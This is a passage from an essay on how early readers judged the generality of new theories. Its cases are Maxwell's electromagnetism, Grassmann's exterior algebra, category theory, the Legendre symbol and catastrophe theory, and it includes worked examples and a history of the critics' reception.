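A careful reader of the 1865 paper had enough evidence to call the theory general. The theory recovered the known laws of electricity and magnetism, correctly described light as a transverse vibration, and predicted a speed for it within the range of optical measurements. Because conductors absorb the waves, it also helped to explain why metals are opaque and most transparent solids are insulators. It made a new testable prediction that, for a non-magnetic material, the square of the refractive index should equal the material's capacity for storing electric charge relative to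 air. The reader could also see that the displacement current was untested and that gravity did not fit the theory.

The later applications were harder to foresee. Maxwell wrote that his theory applied to light, radiant heat "and other radiations if any". Radio waves and X-rays turned out to be such radiations, but nobody in 1865 could have named them. Some of the most important uses were not radiations at all, so even this open-ended phrase did not cover them. Einstein's theory of relativity grew out of the equations, and twentieth-century particle physics adopted the idea that fields are basic.

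Maxwell's expectations were only partly right. Wilczek (2016), in *Unification of force and substance*, notes that Maxwell's mature presentation emphasized the unity of electromagnetism with mechanics, yet by 1931 Einstein was saying that fields could not be interpreted mechanically. In the *Treatise*, Maxwell judged it "extremely improbable" that the theory of molecular charges would survive once people understood electrolysis, the splitting of chemical compounds by a current, but the modern account of electrolysis depends on the charges of individual molecules (Eisenberg, 2026).

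## Grassmann's extension theory and category theory

Maxwell's readers could doubt his theory while agreeing that it would cover a great deal. That position is harder to take in pure mathematics, because anyone who follows the proofs can check the theorems. A sceptic is more likely to call a new framework empty, meaning that it renames what everyone already knew in terms so general that nothing follows from them. Early readers are said to have made this complaint about both the extension theory that Hermann Grassmann, a German schoolteacher, published in 1844 and the category theory that Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane published in 1945. Mathematicians now use both all the time. In both cases, the evidence of what early readers thought is more mixed than the reputation suggests.

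### Multiplying vectors

Grassmann studied theology and languages in Berlin, apparently without taking a course in mathematics, and spent most of his career teaching in schools in Stettin. In the foreword to his book, the *Ausdehnungslehre* ("theory of extension"), he wrote that geometry concerns space, which is given in nature, and that there must be a purely abstract branch of mathematics with similar laws. In this branch one calculates directly with points and directions instead of coordinates, in any number of dimensions.

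The central operation of Grassmann's extension theory is a way of multiplying vectors, now known as the exterior product. Brackets multiply out as usual, and the product of a vector with itself is zero because a vector and itself enclose no area. If e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in a plane, then (e₁ + e₂)(e₁ + e₂) must be zero. Multiplying this out and dropping e₁e₁ and e₂e₂, which are also zero, leaves e₁e₂ + e₂e₁ = 0, so swapping two vectors changes the sign of their product.

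Now let a = 3e₁ + e₂ and b = e₁ + 2e₂. Then

ab = 3e₁e₁ + 6e₁e₂ + e₂e₁ + 2e₂e₂ = 6e₁e₂ − e₁e₂ = 5e₁e₂.

The parallelogram with sides a and b has area 5. The product ba is −5e₁e₂, which represents the same area with the opposite orientation, since the turn from b to a is clockwise.

The same product solves equations. Suppose xa + yb = c, where c = 5e₁ + 5e₂. Multiplying both sides by b on the right removes y, because bb is zero, and leaves x(ab) = cb. Here cb is 5e₁e₂, which equals ab, so x is 1. Multiplying by a on the left gives y = 2. The method works for any number of unknowns. With three, it uses products of three vectors, which are oriented volumes. According to *Hermann Gunther Grassmann* (2008), an entry in the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, the French mathematicians Adhémar de Saint-Venant and Augustin-Louis Cauchy later published a corresponding way of solving equations,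 and a colleague urged Grassmann to claim priority.

### What Grassmann's readers thought

Grassmann knew early on that his method was useful. In 1840 he had to write an essay on the tides for a teaching examination. According to MacTutor's *Hermann Günter Grassmann*, the essay was 200 pages long, gave the first analysis based on vectors, and simplified theory that he took from Lagrange and Laplace. The examiners accepted the essay but did not see the importance of the method.

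Grassmann's best-known early reader was August Möbius, who worked on related geometry and declined to review the book in 1845. In a letter quoted by the historian Albert Lewis in *The Unity of Logic, Pedagogy and Foundations in Grassmann's Mathematical Work* (2004), Möbius wrote that he was not competent to understand the book's philosophical element, and that each time he had tried to study it he was "stopped by the great philosophical generality". Grassmann later recalled that the few mathematicians who gave him their reactions all found the work more philosophical than mathematical.

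They seem to have used "philosophical" to mean roughly what we would call abstract. Lewis takes the word to refer largely to the mathematical foundation that Grassmann laid before he reached his main subject. The book first divides mathematics into four branches, according to whether the elements are equal or different and whether they arise in separate steps or continuously. Arithmetic has equal elements and separate steps, combinatorics has different elements and separate steps, and analysis has equal elements and continuous generation. The theory of extension is the fourth branch, with different elements and continuous generation. The book then gives general laws of connecting and separating, which hold in every branch. A reader who gave up at this point had seen only a classification and some general laws, so Möbius had some excuse for stopping.

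But he did suggest that Grassmann enter a competition in Leipzig to develop Leibniz's old idea of an algebra of geometric figures. Grassmann won it in 1846 with the only entry. Möbius, who was one of the judges, objected that the essay introduced abstract ideas without giving readers an intuitive way to understand them, and he added his own explanatory essay to the published version.

In May 1847 Grassmann asked the Prussian ministry of education to consider him for a university post. The ministry consulted the mathematician Ernst Kummer, who read the prize essay, not the book, and found "commendably good material expressed in a deficient form". Grassmann never got a university post. Kummer's report harmed him, although Kummer criticised the exposition and thought the content was good.

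Merz (1906), in *The Scientific Spirit in England*, reports that the first edition of Grassmann's book ended up as waste paper and that Grassmann attracted no attention for twenty years. Merz wrote six decades later, but Grassmann's own account of how few mathematicians responded also suggests that his work was neglected.

None of these is a clear miss, since nobody on record studied the theory, understood it and concluded that it was narrow. Most mathematicians never got far enough to judge it. The philosophical style is usually blamed, but the new version Grassmann published in 1862 did no better, although he had removed the discussion of the branches of mathematics and the general laws and set the work out in the manner of Euclid. *Hermann Gunther Grassmann* attributes the second failure partly to a lack of specific examples. Yet between 1846 and 1856 Grassmann had published a series of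 less abstract articles that applied the theory to curves and surfaces, in the hope of leading people to the book, and those had failed too. In 1845 he had also used the theory to replace Ampère's law for the force between two small pieces of electric current with a new law. Rudolf Clausius found the new law independently thirty years later, and credited Grassmann when he learned of the earlier work.

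Grassmann remained confident despite all this. In 1862 he described the theory as the keystone of the whole structure of mathematics, and predicted in the same foreword that its time would come, even if it lay unused for another seventeen years or longer. He was broadly right. But a reader in 1862 had little reason to be impressed, because people with worthless systems make such claims too.

### From the book to linear algebra and differential forms

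Recognition began in 1867, when Hermann Hankel became the first to discuss the theory in a book. The prominent mathematician Alfred Clebsch drew attention to it in 1871, and the 1844 version came out again in 1878, the year after Grassmann's death. Also in 1878, William Clifford combined Grassmann's algebra with William Rowan Hamilton's quaternions, a number system for rotations in space. The resulting Clifford algebras are now part of relativistic quantum mechanics. Giuseppe Peano based his geometric calculus of 1888 on Grassmann's work, and the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, who helped popularize vector algebra, preferred Grassmann's concepts to Hamilton's.

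Grassmann's 1844 and 1862 books together contained much of a modern first course in linear algebra. MacTutor quotes the mathematician Desmond Fearnley-Sander, who found in them linear independence, dimension, change of basis and a theorem now named after Ernst Steinitz, who published it in 1913. So some of this material reached the textbooks because other people rediscovered it. This supports Grassmann's judgement that the material was important, but it also means that his books don't deserve all the credit for what linear algebra became.

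The exterior product had a more direct influence. From 1899 Élie Cartan used it to develop differential forms, the expressions that one integrates over curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives. Suppose x = 3u + v and y = u + 2v. The small changes dx and dy multiply by Grassmann's rules, so

dx dy = (3du + dv)(du + 2dv) = 5 du dv.

A small square in the u–v plane therefore becomes a parallelogram with five times the area in the x–y plane. The calculation follows the same steps as the one for ab above, with different objects substituted, so in Kitcher's terms it is the same argument pattern. Physicists can use these forms to write Maxwell's equations as two short equations that hold in both flat and curved space.

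### A vector space and its double dual

*General Theory of Natural Equivalences* (Eilenberg and MacLane, 1945), the paper that introduced category theory, also begins with vector spaces. Eilenberg and MacLane wanted to say exactly what mathematicians mean when they call a construction "natural".

Suppose a vector is a shopping basket that lists amounts of apples and flour, with negative amounts allowed. The baskets form a vector space V. A price list assigns a cost to every basket, and doubling a basket doubles its cost. All possible price lists form a second vector space, the dual V*. It has the same dimension as V, so the two spaces can be matched up, but only by making an arbitrary choice, such as the unit of weight. For example, someone who measures apples in kilograms might match one kilogram with a price of 1 per kilogram. Someone who measures them in half-kilograms would match one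 half-kilogram with a price of 1 per half-kilogram. The second matching pairs one kilogram with a price of 2 per half-kilogram, or 4 per kilogram, which is four times the price in the first.

The dual of V* is the double dual V**. Its members are linear rules that assign a number to every price list. Each basket v gives such a rule, "work out what v costs", without any choice of units. This matches V with V**, at least when V has finite dimension.

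Eilenberg and Mac Lane needed three definitions to state the difference.

- A category consists of objects and of arrows between them. One can follow an arrow from X to Y with an arrow from Y to Z to get an arrow from X to Z. The grouping of a chain of arrows makes no difference, and every object has an identity arrow that does nothing. Vector spaces are the objects of one category, with linear maps as its arrows.
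- A functor turns the objects and arrows of one category into objects and arrows of another, and respects identities and composition. Taking the double dual is a functor. Taking the dual is one that reverses arrows, since a linear map T from V to W turns a price list on W into a price list on V.
- A natural transformation between two functors F and G consists of an arrow from F(V) to G(V) for every object V. For every arrow from V to W, the two routes from F(V) to G(W) must agree.

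For the double dual, one route applies T to a basket v and then takes the rule "work out what T(v) costs". The other takes the rule for v and then carries it across to W. Given a price list g on W, both routes produce g(T(v)), so they agree.

No such family of matchings exists between V and V*. Because the dual reverses arrows, applying T, then the matching θ, then the reversed map T* would have to give the same result as applying θ alone. If T doubles every basket, then T* doubles every price, so the condition becomes 4θ = θ and θ must be zero. But then θ sends every basket to the zero price list, so it isn't a matching.

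### How mathematicians received the 1945 paper

The definitions came out of research on specific problems. In October 1942 Eilenberg and Mac Lane published a long paper on group extensions and homology, and in December a short one on natural isomorphisms in group theory. Both appear in Celebratio Mathematica's *Saunders Mac Lane*. Homology assigns to each space a series of groups that roughly describe its holes. William Lawvere, later a leader in category theory, said in an interview published by CIM, a Portuguese mathematics centre, that Eilenberg and Mac Lane were responding to a need to unify and simplify the advances of the 1930s.

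Eilenberg and Mac Lane made both large and small claims for category theory. In their 1945 paper, they presented it as a continuation of Felix Klein's Erlangen programme of 1872, which classified geometries by their transformations. But in the same paper they described the concept of a category as auxiliary, needed mainly to define functors and natural transformations. Mac Lane recalled much later that Eilenberg had thought no further paper on categories would be necessary.

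Mathematicians often repeat a story that somebody called the paper the most trivial he had ever read. In some versions the speaker is the topologist P. A. Smith, and in others he is a referee or editor who complained that it had no content. The best support is Mac Lane's own recollection, from the 1980s, that a friend had privately told the authors he found the paper to be without content. This is first-hand testimony, but Mac Lane gave it some forty years after the event and did not name the friend. People who tell the more colourful versions do not usually cite a letter or report from the 1940s. Someone probably did find the paper empty, but the exact words are not reliable. In any case, the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* published it.

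At least one important reader, Norman Steenrod, found a use for category theory at once. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mac Lane, Saunders*, he and Eilenberg used functors in the axioms for homology that they announced in 1945 and set out at length in 1952. Topologists then had several ways to construct homology groups, and it was not obvious when they gave the same answer. Eilenberg and Steenrod described a homology theory as a functor with a short list of properties. They proved that any two theories with those properties agree on spaces built from finitely many triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues if they agree on a one-point space. Steenrod also usually gets the credit for the phrase "abstract nonsense", which he probably did not mean as an insult, since he was such an early user of the theory.

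### Grothendieck and Kan

For about a decade, most people who used categories treated them as a language for topology and algebra. Two papers in the late 1950s made it hard to see them as only that.

The first was Alexander Grothendieck's, in 1957. The year before, Henri Cartan and Eilenberg had published a uniform way of constructing homology groups for modules, which are like vector spaces except that one can't always divide by the multipliers. Sheaves, which attach data to the regions of a space, still needed their own constructions. Cartan and Eilenberg's method works if every object fits inside an "injective" one, meaning that any map into it from part of another object extends to the whole of that object. Grothendieck listed axioms for a category that guarantee this and showed that sheaves satisfy them, so a single construction then covered both modules and sheaves.

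Not every category satisfies all his axioms. The finite commutative groups form a category that satisfies the basic ones, but its only injective object is the group with one element, so the construction cannot start. The theorem would therefore be false without its premise about the category.

In 1958 Daniel Kan introduced adjoint functors. Let F be a functor from one category to another, and let G be a functor in the opposite direction. F is left adjoint to G if the arrows from F(X) to Y correspond naturally and one to one to the arrows from X to G(Y). For example, let X be a set and Y a vector space, let F(X) be the vector space with basis X, and let G(Y) be the set of vectors in Y. A linear map from F(X) to Y is determined by where it sends the basis vectors, and each can be sent to any vector in Y, so the linear maps correspond exactly to the functions from X to G(Y).

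Adjointness alone implies that a given G has at most one left adjoint F, apart from relabelling. It also implies that F turns the combination of two objects into the combination of their images, so the vector space on two separate sets together is the direct sum of the vector spaces on each. The same short proof shows how to combine free groups, and why tensor products (a way of multiplying vector spaces) distribute over direct sums. Before Kan, these looked like separate facts with separate proofs.

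Adjoints don't always exist either. For example, there is no "free field" on a set, as there is a free vector space. Such a field would have to map to both the rational numbers and the field with two elements, which no field can do, because 1 + 1 is zero in the second but not in the first.

### General language and strict conditions

People who thought category theory was empty were right that the definition of a category excludes almost nothing. Any collection of things is a category if each thing has only its identity arrow. A single group is also a category, and so is a list of tasks with arrows showing which must come before which. Learning that something forms a category therefore tells us next to nothing about it. If Eilenberg and Mac Lane had only translated known theorems into arrows, their theory would have been a wrapper, like the theory in which God wills every premise of science.

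Patterns stated in the language of category theory can still be strict, just as Newton's mechanics remains strict when stated in English, which can describe any theory. The strictness comes from particular conditions, such as being natural, being adjoint or having enough injectives, and each of these fails in some familiar cases.

Naturality greatly restricts the possible maps from V to V**. If V has dimension n, we can choose n² numbers freely when defining a linear map from V to V**, and a family of such maps requires a separate set of choices for every space. If the family must be natural, we can choose only one number for all of it. On the number line, the map has to be some multiple c of the standard one. Any vector v in any space is the image of the number 1 under some linear map from the line, so the two-route condition forces the family to send v to c times its standard image.

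Readers could have done this calculation in 1945, and the failure of V* was part of the paper's leading example, so there was evidence from the start that the theory was not empty. The evidence that it would be widely useful was much thinner, and consisted mainly of Eilenberg and Mac Lane's own work in topology and the new axioms for homology. A reader who said in 1945 that this was a neat definition with a few uses in topology would have been wrong but not unreasonable. Even Eilenberg, who knew the general theory as well as anyone, apparently expected little more to come of it. The concept of adjoint functors, which later did so much to change the theory's standing, did not yet exist.

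Grassmann's case is similar. His sign rule was forced, and his product could be used both to measure areas and to solve equations, but readers had to get through his division of mathematics into four branches before they could see this.

Still, a strict condition can be uninteresting. The definition "numbers whose digits add up to 17" excludes nearly all numbers, but few mathematicians would want to study it at length.

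### Tappenden on fruitful definitions

The philosopher Jamie Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, asks what separates a valuable definition from a contrivance. He points out that mathematicians often set out to find the right definition and regard finding it as an advance in knowledge, though reviewers tend to give definitions little credit. His main example, the Legendre symbol, looks contrived at first.

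It belongs to the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders. A number p is a square modulo q if some square number leaves the same remainder as p on division by q. The law is that, for two different odd primes p and q, p is a square modulo q exactly when q is a square modulo p, unless both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case exactly one is a square modulo the other. For instance, 7 is a square modulo 3, because 7 and 1² both leave remainder 1 on division by 3, but 3 is not a square modulo 7.

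The Legendre symbol (n/p) is 1 if n is a square modulo p and not divisible by p, −1 if n is not a square modulo p, and 0 if p divides n. With it the law becomes one formula:

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7 the exponent is 3, so the product is −1, as it should be. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalization of the symbol to reduce the eight cases of Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof to two.

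One could object that the cases have only moved from the theorem into the definition. Tappenden compares this to a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn, based on the concept of being either a milkshake or Saturn. The symbol looks similar, because its definition joins three clauses that seem unrelated.

He still thinks the symbol is natural, for reasons that come from mathematics itself. Some are easy to check. For example, the symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, so from (2/7) = 1 and (3/7) = −1 we get (6/7) = −1 without looking for squares. A definition pieced together arbitrarily would not usually have such a convenient property. The more important reason took far longer to emerge. Mathematicians looking for similar laws about cubes and higher powers had to enlarge the number system and restate the question many times. Nearly two centuries after Leonhard Euler's work,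 they arrived at Emil Artin's general reciprocity law, whose central function, the Artin symbol, becomes the Legendre symbol when applied to the original problem.

Tappenden grants that anyone can invent a generalization that contains a given function as a special case, and adds that most such generalizations are uninteresting. This one became important because the research connected arithmetic with the division of the circle, complex analysis and several other fields, and explained why two apparently unrelated questions about primes have linked answers. His criterion is hard to use early, though, because it depends on significant results, and nobody had most of those when the symbol was new.

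The example also exposes a gap in Kitcher's theory, which relies on projectable predicates to rule out contrived unifications. Tappenden had doubted that projectability makes sense in mathematics, where proof settles whether a claim is true. He now doubts this less, partly because Euler conjectured quadratic reciprocity from numerical cases decades before Gauss proved it. So some mathematical concepts support successful predictions, and a judge can test whether a concept does so before there is a proof.

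Sometimes we cannot tell which of two definitions is better while we stay within the original subject. The school definition of a prime is a number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Alternatively, p is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides one of the factors. These definitions pick out the same primes among ordinary whole numbers, but they differ once we allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. There, 2 still has no proper factors, but it fails the second definition because it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), without dividing either of those factors. Number theorists kept the second definition because the most important facts about primes depend on it. Before the number system was enlarged, that definition would have seemed a roundabout way of saying what everybody knew.

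Tappenden's later work, *History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024), treats fruitfulness as a prediction, usually tacit, that an approach will lead to further discoveries. It examines the rival approaches of Bernhard Riemann and Karl Weierstrass to elliptic functions. His *Proof Style and Understanding* describes Riemann's approach as conceptual, while Weierstrass wanted explicit formulas and ways to compute values. When something works in one case, mathematicians want to know whether it is a method that will work elsewhere or just a trick. A reader can check in minutes that the Legendre symbol respects multiplication, or that the double dual passes the two-route test. To find out whether either was a method, people had to try it on problems its inventors had not considered.

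## Catastrophe theory, a framework judged too generously

Catastrophe theory is a mathematical theory of how gradual changes can have sudden effects. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s, and in the 1970s he and others applied it to embryos, aggression in dogs, stock markets and wars. Its central theorem is correct, and mathematicians and physicists still use it. But it did not become the general language for biology and the social sciences that its supporters expected.

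### Thom's theorem

Deakin (2006), in *History of Mathematics*, traces the theory to attempts to describe how a shapeless mass of cells develops into an embryo. The mathematics concerns systems that settle where a quantity called the potential, V, is smallest, as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. V depends on the state of the system and on controls that change slowly. As the controls change, the valley usually moves and the ball moves with it, but sometimes the valley flattens out and the ball rolls into another one, a jump called a catastrophe.

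Thom found that with at most four controls, V can take only seven basic forms near a point where equilibria merge or vanish. *Catastrophe Theory* (Zeeman, 1976), an article in *Scientific American*, lists them. The signs and letters of the controls are conventions.

| Catastrophe | Controls | State variables | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 + ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx |
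| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 + ax³/3 + bx²/2 + cx |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 + ax⁴/4 + bx³/3 + cx²/2 + dx |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + axy + bx + cy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + a(x² + y²) + bx + cy |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax² + by² + cx + dy |

The system may have any number of state variables, because near the point in question all but one or two of them contribute only squared terms, which play no part in the jump. This made the theorem attractive. A brain has billions of neurons, but if only two factors control it and it meets the theorem's conditions, its jumps can involve nothing more complicated than a cusp.

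*Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market* (Robbin, 2013) gives those conditions for two controls. The system must settle at a minimum of a smooth potential, which excludes systems that cycle forever. The potential must also be generic, meaning roughly that a slight change to it would not change the kind of behaviour the system shows. Most potentials are generic, but those of perfectly symmetrical systems may not be.

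Even when a system meets these conditions, the conclusion holds only in a possibly tiny neighbourhood of an equilibrium point, and only after a smooth change of variables. The a and b of the standard form are usually functions of the measured quantities rather than the quantities themselves, and the theorem doesn't specify these functions.

### How the cusp produces a jump

In the cusp, the potential is

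V(x) = x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx.

The equilibria are the points where its slope is zero:

x³ + ax + b = 0.

Apart from borderline cases, this equation has one or three real solutions. A single solution is a minimum of V. If there are three, the outer two are minima and the middle one is a maximum, where the system can't rest. A minimum vanishes by running into the maximum. At that moment the curvature of V, which is 3x² + a, is also zero, so a = −3x². Putting this into the equilibrium equation gives b = 2x³. Then a³ = −27x⁶ and b² = 4x⁶, so

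4a³ + 27b² = 0.

If we plot a against b, this fold condition is a curve with a sharp point, the cusp, at a = b = 0. Inside the curve there are two minima, and outside it there is one.

Suppose a stays at −3 while b rises slowly from −3. At first the only equilibrium is at about x = 2.1. It moves down to 2 when b is −2, to 1.73 when b is 0, and to 1 when b is 2, where it meets the maximum and vanishes. The only minimum left is at −2, so the slightest further increase in b makes x jump from 1 to −2.

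If b now falls, x stays in the lower valley past b = 2 and jumps from −1 to 2 only when b reaches −2. This delay is called hysteresis. A change in a can also cause a jump. If b stays at 2 while a rises from −4, x falls from about 1.7 to 1 and then jumps to −2 as a passes −3. When a is positive, x never jumps. With a = 1, for example, x moves smoothly from 1 to −1 as b goes from −2 to 2.

### Dogs, stock markets and prisons

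The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman gave the theory its name and did the most to apply it outside mathematics. In his best-known example, the controls are a dog's rage and fear, and the state variable is its behaviour, which ranges from retreat through neutrality to attack. Following the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, Zeeman measured rage by how far the dog opens its mouth and fear by how far it flattens its ears. An angry dog that grows more afraid keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly flees, while a frightened dog that grows angrier suddenly attacks. A dog that is both very angry and very frightened is likely to attack or flee rather than stay neutral.

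In the stock-market model, the state variable is how fast share prices are rising or falling. The controls are the excess demand for shares, which corresponds to −b, and the proportion of the market held by speculators, which corresponds to −a. When speculators hold much of the market, a small drop in demand can push it over the fold and cause a crash. The basic model also allows sudden upward jumps, which are rare in real markets. Zeeman explained their rarity by adding a feedback in which falling prices drive speculators away, so the market recovers smoothly around the back of the cusp.

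Zeeman also fitted a cusp to data on disturbances at Gartree Prison in England in 1972. His controls were the prisoners' "alienation", measured by punishment plus segregation, and their "tension", measured by sickness plus applications to the governor plus welfare visits (Rosser, 2003, *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*).

When a cusp offered too few kinds of behaviour, Zeeman moved to the butterfly, which allows a third. His cusp model of war has only hawks, who want to attack, and doves, who want to surrender. The butterfly adds people who want to negotiate. He also used the butterfly for anorexia, with fasting and gorging as two of the states and the trance one therapist used in treatment as the third. As evidence for the therapy, he cited a survey of 1,000 patients in which only this therapist's patients said they had been completely cured.

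### The predictions of the 1970s

In a 1976 article, Zeeman predicted that the theory's most important applications might be in biology and the social sciences, where other mathematics had mostly failed. He suggested that the same mathematics might underlie both how genes shape an embryo and how words shape the imagination. He was more careful about the evidence, calling the behaviour models merely phenomenological, meaning that they described behaviour without explaining it, and writing that only experiments over the coming decade could show the method's worth.

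Others were less careful in their claims. The announcement of a lecture Zeeman gave in 1977 described catastrophe theory as the most important development in mathematics since the invention of calculus. The mathematician Stephen Smale quoted it in a critical review of Zeeman's collected papers (Smale, 1978). Smale knew the subject. According to Rosser, he had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s and later encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study the theory.

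The theory's range was a large part of its appeal. Jones's *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems* (1975) praised it for relating many seemingly dissimilar phenomena. Researchers used the butterfly catastrophe to model the revival of medieval European cities and the parabolic umbilic to model the formation of slums. The theory also became fashionable outside science. Thom inspired a film by Jean-Luc Godard and paintings by Salvador Dalí (Solving for Pattern, *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors*, 2014).

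### The critics

The main attack came in 1977 and 1978 from the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler. Their 1978 paper, *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, took a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman as typical and argued that its catastrophes only restate the fact that discontinuities exist. A modeller who has noticed that threatened countries sometimes make concessions for years and then suddenly fight can draw a surface with a fold in it. The surface then shows countries suddenly fighting because the modeller built that behaviour into it.

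Critics also objected to the variables. In a cusp derived from physics, the law that gives the potential also determines what a and b are. No comparable law required Zeeman to add sickness to welfare visits at Gartree, and a different sum would have moved every point on his graph. Maxwell had no such freedom with his constant k. Rosser, who defends much of the theory, thinks most of the criticism of the prison study is valid.

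Few of the models made numerical predictions. A model might imply that a dog would flee suddenly, but not at what degree of fear. Some predicted order or direction. Zeeman's model of territorial fish implies that a fish chasing an intruder will turn back farther from its nest than the point where a fleeing fish will turn and fight. Measuring both distances would test this, so models that make such predictions have some testable content.

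Zeeman also used a local theorem as if it were global. He wrote that from the dog's two modes of behaviour one could deduce "the shape of the entire surface". But behaviour can have two modes without any cusp. If a second control had no effect, x would always follow the curve for a = −3 described above. There would be two possible states whenever b was between −2 and 2, but the two fold lines would be parallel, so they would never meet at a cusp. Thom's theorem gives the shape of the surface near a cusp point, but it doesn't guarantee that there is a cusp point near an observed jump.

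Many of the models also lacked a potential. Some used time as a control, which the theorem does not allow when the system runs downhill to a minimum. Thom replied that one could sometimes embed a catastrophe in a larger system that includes time. Rosser accepts this but notes that it would be very hard to tell in practice whether the larger system meets the necessary condition.

### The defenders

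Some of the criticism was bad. Sussmann and Zahler argued that local data can never confirm a global shape, because one can fit any surface to a set of points. As Rosser points out, this would rule out statistical tests of any nonlinear model. They also called Zeeman's 1974 stock-market model unscientific because some of its traders did not have rational expectations. That complaint was respectable in 1977, when many economists assumed that all traders were rational, but much less so after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones average fell by 22 per cent. Economists now commonly use models in which, as in Zeeman's, some traders know what shares are worth and others chase trends.

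Rosser concludes that this model has regained its respectability. But the part that survived was the idea that a market becomes unstable when trend-chasers outnumber better-informed traders. One could hold this hypothesis about traders without knowing Thom's theorem, and few of the newer models use catastrophe theory explicitly. So their success is better evidence for Zeeman's economic intuition than for his framework.

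The available statistical methods were also better than critics usually acknowledged. The statistician Loren Cobb developed one from 1978 onward, and two economists used it to fit a cusp to American inflation between 1957 and 1983. They placed the cusp point at about 7 per cent for both unemployment and expected inflation. Rosser calls this one of the few attempts in economics to estimate such a model from data.

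Thom defended the theory differently. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*, he wrote that critics who dismissed it as mere analogy were unknowingly describing its proper aim, which was to classify all possible analogous situations. In 1983 he conceded that the main criticism of the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded". *Catastrophe theory and its critics* also grants that the practical results are limited but defends the theory's philosophical importance. These replies are consistent, but they abandon the claim that had attracted most of the attention, which was that the theory could help with practical problems such as predicting prison riots.

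### Why the theory works for light

Sunlight reflected inside a coffee cup forms a bright curve with a sharp point on the surface of the coffee. Such curves are called caustics, and catastrophe theory accounts for them very well. As Robbin explains, light travels at right angles to a wavefront, a curve on which all the waves are in step. To find which rays reach a point P, one finds where on the wavefront the distance to P is stationary, meaning that a tiny step along the wavefront hardly changes it. Distance therefore serves as the potential, and the coordinates of P are the controls.

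Take the wavefront y = u²/2, where u is the horizontal position, with light travelling upwards from it. Half the squared distance from a place on it to the point (X, Y) is

V = ½(X − u)² + ½(Y − u²/2)².

Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero and multiplying by 2 gives

u³ + 2(1 − Y)u − 2X = 0.

This is the equilibrium equation of the cusp, with a = 2(1 − Y) and b = −2X. The fold condition becomes 27X² = 8(Y − 1)³, a curve with a sharp point at (0, 1). One ray reaches each point outside the curve, and three reach each point inside it. At (0, 3), for example, the equation is u³ − 4u = 0, so the rays come from u = −2, 0 and 2. Two rays merge on the curve, which makes it bright.

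The geometry determined a and b here, so nobody had to choose them. Physics supplied the potential, since light follows paths of stationary travel time. There are two controls on a flat screen and three in space, both within the theorem's limit. An ordinary cup or a rippled swimming pool is irregular enough to be generic. A perfect lens can focus light to a single point, which is not one of the seven forms, but even a slight flaw spreads that point into a caustic that is one of them. Physicists want to know the shape of the caustic close to a cusp, and the theorem gives that local information.

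The restriction limits the stable forms a caustic can take. On a screen, its only stable features are folds and cusps. According to Zeeman, a stationary caustic in space can have only three kinds of singular point. He also reports that the physicist Michael Berry used the umbilic catastrophes to predict new results about caustics and fluid flow, and then confirmed them by experiment.

The buckling of a beam works in much the same way, because engineers can write down its energy. Biology has intermediate cases, such as a study in which ecologists started from a model of predators and prey and used a fold to study how much trout people could take from the Great Lakes without causing a collapse.

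The mathematics also flourished as part of singularity theory, the study of the points at which smooth functions and surfaces fold or otherwise degenerate. Singularity theory was older than catastrophe theory, and Hassler Whitney had described the fold and the cusp in 1955. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold and others extended the classification far beyond Thom's seven forms. The mathematician Ian Stewart charted some twenty extensions from the previous decade in a survey in *Catastrophe Theory* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983), a report for the US Office of Naval Research.

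### Warning signs before the critics

Stewart, who defended catastrophe theory, pointed out that physicists deduce catastrophes from theories they already have, whereas social scientists usually hypothesize them after observing a jump. Readers of Zeeman's article could have noticed this difference in 1976. The article covers the buckling beam and light caustics as well as the aggressive dog, and the potential comes from a known law only in the physical cases.

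They could also have noticed that Zeeman's claim changed. He first stated the theorem with its conditions, that the process minimizes or maximizes some function and has no more than four controls. Later in the same paragraph, he left out these conditions and wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". Elsewhere in the article, he pointed out that some brain activity, like the alpha rhythm, is cyclic, and that nobody yet knew the rules for jumps between cycles.

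Thom's theorem covers every generic potential with up to four controls. It doesn't follow that many sudden changes in the world come from such potentials, or that anyone can find the potential when they do. People who admired the theorem's generality often treated it as evidence that the theory applied widely, but only the applications could provide that evidence.

Another test was to ask what would have counted against the dog model. If a dog suddenly flees, it has crossed the fold. If it backs down gradually, it has gone around the back of the cusp, where there is no fold. If it settles on some behaviour in between, the modeller can replace the cusp with a butterfly catastrophe. The modeller can also remove hysteresis, the delay in switching between behaviours, by using Maxwell's convention, a rule Zeeman added because water normally boils and steam condenses at the same temperature. In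 physics, averaging over many particles can justify the rule, but a modeller of dogs could adopt it simply because the dog showed no delay.

With so much freedom to choose the variables, a modeller can fit the cusp to almost any sudden change, so the unity between dogs, markets and prisons is largely spurious. In Kitcher's terms, the equation was strict but had loose filling instructions, the rules for what its variables may stand for. For caustics, the controls must be positions and the potential must come from the path of the light, whereas for prisons the controls can be almost any two quantities that separate the quiet weeks from the violent ones. Adding more such examples did not make the framework more general, because each was about as easy to produce as the last.

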